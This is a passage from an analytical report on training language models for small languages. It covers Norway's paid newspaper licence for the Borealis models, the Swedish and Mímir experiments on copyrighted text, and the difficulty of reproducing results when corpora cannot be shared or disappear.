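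Training on news alone made a model with 3 billion weights worse, lowering its average score from 39.7 to 37.0. The researchers attribute the drop to the model forgetting some of what it had learned before. When they replaced part of the news with code, English and general Swedish text, each making up 10% of the mixture, the average rose to 41.5. The added text came from Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens that are out of copyright or under open licences. Adding only English and Swedish gave 39.0, lower than adding either one alone, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

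The full mixture had a larger effect on a model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the version of this model trained with low-rank adaptation, which limits forgetting by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. The facts test asks about Sweden. On both the facts test and the quiz, a score of 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. Apertus is a Swiss model whose developers excluded web pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling.

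| Model (8 billion weights) | General Swedish tests | Newsroom tasks | Quiz | Facts about Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 48.7 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 18.4 |
| Ministral 3 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 60.1 | 20.6 |
| Ministral 3 with news and Common Corpus | 57.4 | 44.5 | 71.4 | 42.2 |

The score for facts about Sweden doubled, while the average on general Swedish tests fell slightly. Much of that fall came from tests machine-translated from English. The model's ability to find names in articles hardly changed, but it got worse at sorting articles by topic.

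The newspapers account for only part of the gain. Common Corpus contains the Swedish Wikipedia, and adding its Swedish text to the smaller models' training data improved their quiz scores every time. Borggren and colleagues did not train a model on the openly licensed text alone, so their results do not show how much the news added.

The Norwegian warm-started models gained no world knowledge from publishers' text. The Swedish model was trained on each article about four times, in a mixture that was 70% news, while newspapers made up only 11% of the extended Norwegian corpus. Some of the Norwegian questions were about general science, which newspapers are unlikely to help with. A newspaper archive may therefore be most useful to developers who want a model to know about a particular country, and the benefit may not show up on a broad test.

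### Leaving protected text out

Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what developers lose by respecting opt-outs. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights with and without pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. Excluding those pages made practically no difference to the models' general knowledge. Excluding major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research, where a few companies control much of the good text.

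A small language may be more like biomedicine than like general English, because few other pages repeat what a blocked newspaper has reported. Swedish has enough other text to make up for blocked sources. Although its developers respected opt-outs, Apertus did slightly better than Ministral 3 on the Swedish quiz and was only two points behind on facts about Sweden, but it was ten points behind on general Swedish tests. The two models differ in much more than their treatment of opt-outs, so this is weak evidence about how respecting them affects performance.

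In the Mímir project, some publishers objected to the use of about a billion words of newspapers in the base corpus, and models trained without those words performed about as well. But those words made up only 2.5% of the corpus, and most low-resource languages have fewer than a billion words of text in total.

Openly licensed collections avoid the legal problem, but they contain more text in languages with large public archives. Borggren and colleagues could take about 1.2 billion tokens of Swedish from Common Corpus for their mixture. For a language with few publications old enough to be out of copyright, licensing may provide text that no open collection can replace.

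### The price of Norway's newspapers

On 19 December 2025 the National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses the copying of texts on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* gives the price as 45 million kroner for 2026 (about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar), rising each year with consumer prices. The Mímir project relied on the provisions for text mining in research in Norwegian law and on the rights holders' consent. The contract goes further by letting the library publish the resulting models for companies and public bodies to use.

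The contract covers only text from the press and excludes books, magazines, weeklies, the specialist press and all pictures. The library may not share the training corpus without the rights holders' agreement.

It also limits how new the text can be, but the wording is unclear. It covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could mean either the newest year of news or everything except the newest year. The Norwegian version from Kopinor (2026) is no clearer. NbAiLab's *borealis-4b* documentation, from the library's AI laboratory, measures the year from the model's release, so the cutoff moves forward over time. The library used no text from after 1 January 2025 for its 2026 models. Publishers can therefore keep selling recent news without competition from the model.

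Kopinor signed on behalf of 23 organisations, but many journalists and small publishers belong to none of them. The contract therefore uses an extended collective licence, which by law also covers non-members. Without one, the library would have to find every freelancer who wrote for a local paper. The licence takes effect only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative of the field. If the licence does not cover the library's use, the library and Kopinor split the cost of outside claims equally.

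Rights holders can still exclude a whole publication or individual articles, for instance because of defamation or privacy, and the library must update its corpus every three months. Exclusions apply only to future training. The library can renegotiate or leave the agreement if the remaining text no longer represents Norwegian in amount, language, genre and period.

The contract also protects the publishers' main business. The library may not train or distribute specialised models that can deliver news services. Users of its models must accept a licence that forbids them to recreate the training text on purpose or to build a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026). The library must look for violations and can withdraw the licence from a user who ignores a warning, but it may struggle to enforce the licence once thousands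 of people have downloaded the weights.

### The Borealis models

The library uses the newspapers in a family of models called Borealis. It released the first ones in May 2026, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights, all built on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Each size came in a full version and an open version. Only the full version's training included about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs, made from licensed newspaper articles.

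The National Library of Norway (2026) reports that the full Borealis models, trained with licensed text, were slightly better on some measures than those trained without it. This is the cleanest comparison of the two, but it covers instruction training with a tiny part of the archive. The library expected larger differences after pre-training on the newspapers. It also noted that NorMistral, an older Norwegian model, remained very strong on some translation tasks and in Sámi, a group of indigenous languages in northern Scandinavia.

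Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* describes the launch of Borealis 2 on 10 August as the first time anyone had used copyrighted Norwegian newspapers in both pre-training and later training of language models. Sigma2, a state company, supplied the computing power (*Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*, 2026).

NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* documents one of these models, a preview with 26 billion weights built on Google's Gemma 4. The model's additional training text contains 35.9 billion words before repetition, including 3.5 billion from licensed newspapers. The newspapers' share varies greatly by language. Norwegian has two written forms, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk.

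| Language | All text (million words) | Licensed newspapers (million words) | Newspapers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24,311 | 3,223 | 13% |
| Nynorsk | 1,112 | 318 | 29% |
| Northern Sámi | 42 | 0.02 | 0.06% |

The licence thus contributed most to Nynorsk, where the newspapers supply over a quarter of the text. The library then repeated the Nynorsk text ten times to give it more weight. For Northern Sámi, by far the smallest of the three, the newspapers added 24,000 words. The library obtained nearly all its Northern Sámi text from the web and from a collection built by language technologists. The contract refers to models that reflect Norwegian and Sámi language and culture, but a licence can only add text that newspapers have published.

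NbAiLab gives no test scores for this model and no comparison with one trained without the newspapers, so the effect of pre-training on the newspapers is unknown. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) independently tests Borealis 2 and the Gemma 4 model it is built on, but only on figures set by Norwegian law. Old newspapers contain many fees and limits that have since changed, so training on them could make a model give outdated answers more often.

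Borealis 2 did not give outdated figures more often than Gemma 4. Of the 411 questions that both models answered in a usable form, Borealis 2 alone gave an outdated figure on 10 and Gemma 4 alone on 11. Both models answered very few of the 503 questions correctly. Borealis 2 got 14 right and Gemma 4 got 23, a difference small enough to be chance. Nicolaysen, whose company sells evaluations of language models, points out that the two models differ in all the training the library added, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the newspapers.

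#### Building on Google's model

According to the contract's preamble, global technology companies have built their AI largely on "unlawful use of copyrighted works". A later clause excludes from the contract any training a base model had before the library received it. The library could therefore build on Gemma, regardless of what Google had trained it on, and pay Norwegian publishers for the text the library added. Google may already have trained on some of those publishers' articles without paying for them.

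In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"), Nygård-Hansen (2026) welcomes Borealis 2 as a step towards Norwegian control over AI but sees a long way to go before real digital sovereignty. A warm start from an existing model was still the sensible technical choice, because it helped so much in the Mímir experiment. But in that experiment, protected text gave almost no benefit to warm-started models. The contract says that Mímir established the "substantial value" of such text, which is a fair reading only of the results for models trained from scratch.

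### No money for books

Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement on books, but it cannot start without funding. The government presented its 2027 budget on 7 October 2026. A week later, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association complained to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, that the budget included the second year's payment for newspapers but "not a single krone" for books (Kopinor, *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* ["Half done is not well done, Lubna!"], 2026).

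This account comes from the people who would receive the money, and it does not include the government's reasons. According to Digi.no, the government said in August that it wanted to improve models in modern Norwegian while respecting copyright, and it described its funding as compensation for newspapers. It also had little choice about paying the newspapers, because neither side can end that contract before January 2028. The books were the part of the programme it could leave out without breaking an agreement.

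The government could have found some support for its decision in the Mímir results. Newspapers alone gave a gain of 6.4%, while newspapers and all books together gave 5.2%. Newspapers and non-fiction together did best, though by less than a point. On these figures, a ministry that had already paid for newspapers would expect little more from also buying the books.

But the experiment was not a good test of what Kopinor says books offer: long, connected texts, complex arguments and specialist knowledge. The Mímir models took in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,250 words, so they could not learn how an argument develops over a chapter. None of the nine skills required a long text, either. Books might do better in a newer experiment with longer passages. The library is well placed to run one because it has the scans and an agreement that needs only funding.

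### Could poorer countries pay?

Norway pays about eight kroner per inhabitant each year, which works out to roughly 13 kroner ($1.30) per thousand words for the 3.5 billion words of newspapers in Borealis 2. The contract does not set a price per word, and the library may use more of the archive later, but the figure gives a rough idea of what another country might pay.

At that rate, the weekly newspaper with 40 million words in its archive would receive about $51,000 a year. A university in a poor country could hardly afford this from its own budget. Prices would probably be lower there, because publishers compare an offer with what they could otherwise earn. Kenya's income per person is about a fortieth of Norway's, and a proportional price would be about $1,300 a year. Even the full Norwegian rate would be a small expense for most governments, though they might have more urgent uses for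 the money.

The total cost also depends on how long a country has to pay. If the Norwegian contract ends, models that the library has already released remain valid, so a poorer country could try to negotiate one or two years of access, train a model and stop paying. Publishers would presumably want more per year for a short deal, but the total might still be lower. The country would have to pay again to train a newer model on the newspapers.

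The licence fee covers only permission to use the text, which Norway already had in digital form. Its national library had spent years scanning books and newspapers, the law provided for extended collective licences, and Kopinor could negotiate for nearly the whole industry. In many countries, a ministry willing to pay would find that volumes in several archives were still unscanned and that no organisation could grant a licence on the authors' behalf. Scanning, correcting the text and tracing the rights holders could easily cost more than the licence.

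Computing is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Training the warm-started Mímir model without publishers' text took 13,800 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $41,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. That is less than 1% of one year's payment to Kopinor. But the model had 40 billion words to train on, and most low-resource languages have a tiny fraction of that.

A licence may therefore be most valuable in languages with the least other text. The Norwegian newspapers were added to tens of billions of words from the web. In a language with 5 million words online, the weekly newspaper's archive would increase the available text ninefold, and it might contain most of what anyone has written about the region's politics, farming and football. Nobody has yet repeated the Mímir experiment in such a language. A small version would take little compute, because with so little text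 a few short training runs would be enough to compare models with and without the newspaper.

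## Why pre-training results for small languages are hard to reproduce

Norway's contract with its newspaper publishers cites the Mímir experiment as establishing the value of copyrighted text. Researchers outside the project cannot check the experiment's central comparison because they have neither the copyrighted text nor the models trained on it. Results for other small languages are often just as hard to check, because copyright prevents sharing the text or because the text is no longer online.

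### Three ways to check a result

A second team may want to rerun the same training, test the finding on similar text, or inspect the original text for errors and leaked test questions.

| Aim | What the team needs | What it can do with the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the training | The same text, code and settings, and enough computing power | Only repeat the tests on the finished model |
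| Test the finding on similar text | A precise description of the method, comparable text and the same tests | Use the original model for comparison |
| Inspect the text | The text itself, or at least a way to search it | Look for passages the model has memorised |

A rerun can reveal whether a result came from chance or a coding mistake, but it rarely produces exactly the same model, because different chips and software round numbers differently. To measure the variation, the three Mímir partners each trained a control model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same corpus with the same settings. De la Rosa and colleagues report that the final losses differed by less than 0.05, which is close enough to confirm a large effect. But when Foroutan and colleagues gave small languages more weight, the English loss rose by only 0.03, and a rerun on other machines might not confirm a change that small.

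A team trying to reproduce a result also needs the right settings. In *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, Asadpour (2026) examined a release of three computer voices for Central Kurdish. The settings file lists eight graphics processors and eleven epochs (passes over the data). But the accompanying paper reports one processor and learning curves of about 275,000 steps, far more than eleven epochs on eleven hours of recordings would take. An engineer would probably recognise the file's values as leftovers from a template, but a community linguist might use them and conclude that the method doesn't work.

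The voices also have a NoDerivs licence, because the writers and narrators of the audiobooks did not agree to a broader one. Asadpour interprets the licence as allowing other teams to retrain or correct the models privately but not to publish the results, which makes their checks of little use to anyone else.

Researchers can test a finding on similar text without the original corpus. The Swedish news experiment did this, in effect, by testing what newspapers add to a model, a question already studied for Norwegian. But when two such experiments disagree, the cause may be the text, the language, the base model or an error in one of them, and only a rerun on the original corpus can separate these causes.

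Researchers need to be able to inspect the training corpus because a model can score well on a test simply by having seen it in training. Mímir's sentiment test consists of professional reviews, which newspapers publish in large numbers, and sentiment accounted for over a quarter of the extended model's gain. One of the knowledge tests uses quizzes from the broadcaster NRK, which also supplied text for the project. Researchers would have to search the corpus to find out whether it contained the same reviews or quizzes.

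A team that has a model's weights but not its training text can give the model the first half of a test question and see if it completes the rest word for word. If it does, the question was almost certainly in the training text. Failure to complete it tells the team little, because a model can benefit from a text that it cannot recite.

### What the Mímir team could release

De la Rosa and colleagues planned to release their base corpus and the models trained on it, since they had permission to redistribute all of its text. They never planned to publish the models trained on publishers' books and newspapers. But once the partners knew the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements, mainly those that allowed the use of newspapers for language technology. The team then had to withhold the base models as well.

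It removed the disputed newspapers, about a billion words, and called the remaining corpus "core". It trained two new models on this corpus, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B's weights, and released both under a permissive licence.

Outsiders can download the core models and run them through NorEval, the public test suite that the project used. But they don't have the base models, so they can't confirm the team's report that the core models perform as well. The 6.7% gain from the extended corpus is even harder to check, because it also depends on a model that the team never meant to release.

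The main obstacle to reproducing the results is obtaining the 27 billion words of publishers' text, since a core model could replace the base model in a new experiment. The other obstacle is computing power. Training the base and extended models from scratch took about 100,000 processor-hours in total, or six weeks on 100 processors.

The rights holders had some reason to reconsider. They had agreed to let their text be used for language technology before generative AI became a commercial product, and the experiment then suggested that newspapers were worth paying for. Other researchers face the same risk, because once a study shows that a text is valuable, its owner has a reason to stop giving it away. The withdrawal may have come too late to keep the text private, as earlier datasets such as the Norwegian Colossal Corpus already included newspapers released for language technology.

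#### Who can use the newspapers now

The 2025 contract between the National Library and Kopinor lets the library share trained models, but not the corpus. Norwegian universities may share models they train on the newspapers for research, on the same terms as the library, if the library has a legal basis outside the contract for giving them the text.

A university in another country would have to get permission from the rights holders itself. The library would then help deliver the text, but the clause covers delivery for developing services and does not mention checking research.

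Even the library may be unable to repeat its own training exactly, because rights holders can have articles removed every three months. The library keeps a record of the deletions but can't recover the deleted text from it. After a year, the corpus used to train the 2026 models may no longer exist in the same form, unless some other rule lets the library keep an old version.

### Sources that disappear

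Many developers of small corpora publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, which avoids redistributing it but relies on the sites staying online. In the Congolese Radio Corpus, 402 of the 405 source addresses are dead, according to van Gassen. A second team could recover less than 1% of the sources from the original sites.

In *LLiMba*, Ballore (2026) adapted an existing model with 3 billion weights to Sardinian, a language with about a million speakers. He did not fully check the copyright status of his sources, so he published his collection software, the web addresses and the book titles, but not the text. He warns that some sources may have since changed or disappeared.

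| Source | Sardinian tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six websites | 4.90 million | 43% |
| Sardinian Wikipedia | 2.58 million | 22% |
| Translated books | 2.01 million | 18% |
| Pages from Common Crawl | 1.77 million | 15% |
| Poetry, song lyrics and bilingual text | 0.22 million | 2% |

If the six websites were equally large, losing one would remove about 7% of the corpus. No single website supplies 7% of the English text in a large web corpus such as HPLT 3.0, where that share would be over a trillion tokens.

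Suppose that every site has a 5% chance of closing each year. After five years, the average share of sites still online is 77% for both languages. The difference is in how far the actual share can stray from that average. If *p* is the chance that a site survives and *n* is the number of equally large sites, the standard deviation of the surviving share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If sites hold equal amounts of text and each has an independent 23% chance of becoming unavailable, the standard deviation of the share of text lost is 17 percentage points for six sites and 0.04 for a million. An English corpus drawn from a million sites would shrink by almost exactly 23% and still contain much the same mixture of text. The Sardinian team, with only six sites, might lose nothing or half of its web text.

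The text that disappears may also be of a kind that no other source contains. Sardinian news sites use the common written standard, while institutions publish in Campidanese, the southern variety. If an institutional site closed, a team trying to reproduce an earlier model might lose much of its Campidanese text and train a noticeably different model. English has other news and official documents to replace those that disappear.

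A corpus can be hard to reproduce even when its source pages are still online. Standard language detectors do not recognise Sardinian, so Ballore kept documents that his detector labelled as Italian, Portuguese, Spanish or Catalan. A later version of the detector could label the same pages differently, and the same software would then build a different corpus.

### Sharing a corpus without publishing it

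Researchers have several ways to help a second team reproduce their results without putting the full text online, but most were designed for collections smaller than a pre-training corpus.

#### Addresses and checksums

A developer can publish the address, download date and checksum of every document. A checksum is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing a single character gives a different code. Another team can then download the documents, clean them with the same software and compare the checksums. If they match, the team has the same text, but if they differ, it knows only that something has changed, not what the original contained.

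Rebuilding a corpus works much better from an archived copy than from live websites. In *Lit2Vec*, Amiri, Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe a corpus of 582,683 chemistry articles that others can rebuild from one fixed release of a public collection. They publish the software, the list of articles and a frozen copy of the licence records, because today's records might lead to a different selection. They did not have to publish the articles themselves, but anyone rebuilding the corpus depends on the public collection keeping that release available.

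This approach works at pre-training scale. A standard 32-byte checksum for each of FineWeb2's 5 billion documents would take up about 160 gigabytes, and Common Crawl keeps the archived pages. The approach is of little use for paywalled newspapers, which are not in the archive. The second team also needs its own legal basis, because it makes its own copies.

#### Shuffled sentences and extracts

Some developers publish the sentences of a corpus in random order so that nobody can read the original articles. The shuffled sentences are enough for building a tokenizer or a language detector. A model trained on them would learn grammar and vocabulary but not how one sentence follows from another, so its results would be weak evidence about training on whole articles.

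Shuffling the sentences in a corpus does not remove the copyright in them. In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that even eleven words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

Extracts keep the text in order but leave most of it out. Developers of annotated collections of novels have published only the first chapters, or up to ten chapters per book, hoping that this falls within research exceptions. A tenth of the weekly newspaper's archive is 4 million words, and researchers cannot confirm a pre-training result obtained with all 40 million by training a model on that tenth.

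Random extracts are more useful for inspection. If another team can read 2,000 randomly chosen documents, it can estimate the share in the wrong language to within about two percentage points, but it will probably miss a leaked test question, which may occur only once in the corpus.

#### Training on the holder's machines

If a library allows training on its own computers, an outside team can test its code on a small sample and then send the code to the library, which runs it on the full corpus. Staff then check the results for copied passages before releasing the scores or weights.

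Of these methods, only training inside the library allows an exact rerun on text that nobody may redistribute, as long as the library has kept the same version. Few libraries have the computers to train on a large corpus. The Mímir team used a supercomputer, a university cluster and Google's cloud chips, and trained three models on publishers' text using the Google chips. At that scale, the text may have to leave the library even if no other researcher receives a copy.

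Small corpora make the method easier. Ballore's further pre-training on Sardinian took 5.5 hours on one consumer graphics card, and training the South African model MzansiLM took 27 hours on four processors. A national library could afford this equipment, but it would also need staff to run the code and decide whether the trained weights may leave the library.

#### Non-reversible hashing

Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, propose a way to share annotations of copyrighted novels. An annotation might mark each word that belongs to a person's name. Users must already own the novel, and the method transfers the annotations to their copy:

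1. The creator splits the novel into words and punctuation marks and annotates them.
2. Software turns each word into a 64-character code with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and keeps only two characters. In the three novels that the researchers tested, each word shares its short code with about 118 others on average, so a list of codes for every word in the dictionary does not reveal which one the author used.
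3. The creator publishes the short codes and the annotations, but not the words.
4. The user splits and encodes their own copy in the same way.
5. An alignment program looks for matching stretches in the two sequences of codes. Neighbouring words usually settle which match is correct.
6. Further steps try to repair the gaps. They split or join words differently, ask a small language model for a missing word, try other capitalisation, and reuse matches from elsewhere in the book.

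When two copies of a text are identical, every annotation ends up on the right word. With a closely related edition, 0.21% to 1.3% of words were misaligned, and with heavily revised editions, up to about 8% were. With simulated scanning errors in 20% of words, the error rate was 6.66%. Names are harder to align than other words. In one test on *Moby Dick*, 0.82% of all words were misaligned, but 3.52% of names lost at least one word.

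Aligning a novel usually took under ten seconds without the language model, but with the model, the censored British edition of *Moby Dick* took nearly three hours. In the worst case, the time grows with the square of the text's length, so the program would have to process a newspaper archive one issue at a time.

The protection may be weaker than it looks. Two characters allow 256 codes, so each code matches about one word in 256. A good language model can often narrow the next word to a few dozen candidates, and the code would then usually leave only one. Amalvy and colleagues acknowledge that their repair steps could in theory help someone reconstruct a text, but argue that in practice this requires a very similar copy. Someone with a stronger language model than theirs might need much less than that, though the risk is smaller in a language that models predict badly.

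Hashing doesn't solve the problem for pre-training, which needs the text itself and usually has no annotations to share. A second team would need its own copy of every article, and for a small newspaper the only other copy may be in a library. The hashes could still help two institutions that both hold the archive check how closely their scans match.

### Apertus, a fully open model

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by training only on text that others can also obtain. The Swiss project Apertus did this for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It used 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025). The project released the weights, saved versions from different stages of training, the training code and the software that rebuilds the data.

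They also applied opt-outs to pages that Common Crawl had collected before the sites objected:

1. They ranked websites by the amount of text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2, and selected the top million English and the top million non-English sites.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and looked for rules that blocked AI crawlers.
3. If a site blocked them, they removed its text from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024.
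4. If they could not retrieve the file, they kept the text.

The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. It is stricter than checking only the rules in force on the day of the crawl, but it may miss small sites. A village newspaper with a few hundred pages could fall outside the top million sites, so its opt-out would have no effect, and a newspaper that has closed can no longer opt out.

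Opt-outs also make an exact rerun harder. A team that checks robots.txt today will remove different sites and get a different corpus. To repeat the original training, it has to use the robots.txt rules from January 2025, even if a publisher has objected since. A university that relies on the EU's research exception could do that, but a company would have to respect the newer opt-outs.

Few teams could repeat Apertus's full training run, which used up to 4,096 graphics processors. For most researchers, the open data is more useful for tracing errors, which they could not do if the data were secret. For example, Apertus used FineWeb2's text in smaller languages without further quality filtering, so the pages that auditors found mislabelled as Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic probably went into its training.

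Open data also lets researchers change the training text and test the effect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) took English text from Common Corpus and removed sentences with a particular grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself" and "herself". They trained one model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the first had learned the pattern from them. They then tested whether influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an answer, could identify those sentences. The examples they found were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern.

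These models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The low end is about the size of the weekly newspaper's archive, and the high end is about the size of all the Basque text in HPLT 3.0. A team with open text in a small language could run the same kind of experiment.

A team that repeated the Mímir experiment with Apertus 8B as the base model could first search that model's training data for Norwegian newspapers, which nobody outside Mistral can do for Mistral's model.

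Apertus also has a safeguard against memorisation. It uses a modified training objective, the Goldfish loss, which leaves out about 2% of the tokens. Training never corrects the model's predictions for those tokens, so the model is less able to reproduce a whole passage. The developers tested this by inserting extracts from old books into the training data up to 128 times, and the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even at the maximum. This could make it safer to publish the weights of models for languages whose developers have to repeat their text many times.

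### Does "open source AI" require the data?

Apertus goes further than most models that companies describe as open. Many developers release only the weights, which lets others use and adapt a model but not rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, approved a separate definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, developers must provide the weights, the training code and the code that created the dataset. They must also provide the complete training data or, if they cannot distribute it, enough detail for others to reproduce it.

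Critics mainly object to the alternative to releasing the data. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, still rejected it a year later. Some critics also doubt that the term "open source" suits AI, or fear that it will lose its meaning for software.

*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a contribution to the organisation's forum, proposes a compromise in which developers would have to use publicly available data but would not need the right to put it under an open licence. Common Crawl would qualify because anyone can download it, even though other people own the pages.

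None of these rules suits a model trained on a closed newspaper archive. The critics' rule and the compromise would both exclude it. The official definition might admit it if the developer described the data well enough, but no description lets an outsider reproduce seventy years of a newspaper that only the publisher and a library hold. The strict rule at least tells users what they can check. It would also deny the label to a national library that had published everything its licence allowed. (Norway's full Borealis models would fail for another reason, since their licence forbids certain uses.)

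### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The template is meant to help rights holders and researchers while protecting trade secrets, so it requires much less information than someone would need to repeat the training. The last column of the table applies each rule to Basque.

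| Subject | What developers must disclose | What it could reveal about Basque text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Only the range for all languages together |
| Languages | A description in words, especially of official EU languages | Perhaps that the data includes Basque, which is not an official EU language |
| Public datasets | The name of any dataset with over 3% of all the public text used | Nothing about a separate Basque dataset, unless it is very large |
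| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of sites by amount of text, or fewer for small companies | Large sites, but probably not a local newspaper |
| Text licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any | Neither the publisher nor the amount |

If a model used 15 trillion tokens of public text, its developer would only have to name datasets larger than 450 billion tokens. All the Basque text in HPLT 3.0 comes to less than 1% of that threshold. Developers also do not have to list individual works or give the exact mixture of sources, so the summary cannot show how often a model was trained on a Basque article or whether a test question leaked into the training data.

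If a company names FineWeb2 as training data, researchers can start by inspecting that corpus for errors the model may have learned from. The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used text from a particular site.

The duty to publish a summary of a model's training content has applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing it a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. More may have appeared since enforcement began.

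The Apertus document scored highest of the five, with 93% for transparency. Bria, a company that trains only on licensed data, scored 87%, although the template requires very little information about such data. A high score therefore means that a developer filled in the form well, but outsiders may still know almost nothing about the training text. The summary for the Polish model Bielik includes more about small languages than the template requires, because its developers used an optional field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

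Bielik, which its developers built on a Mistral model, also illustrates a disclosure gap that affects many models for small languages. For such models, the template asks only for the text that the new developer added and a link to the base model's summary, if there is one. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so the base model's pre-training text remained undisclosed.
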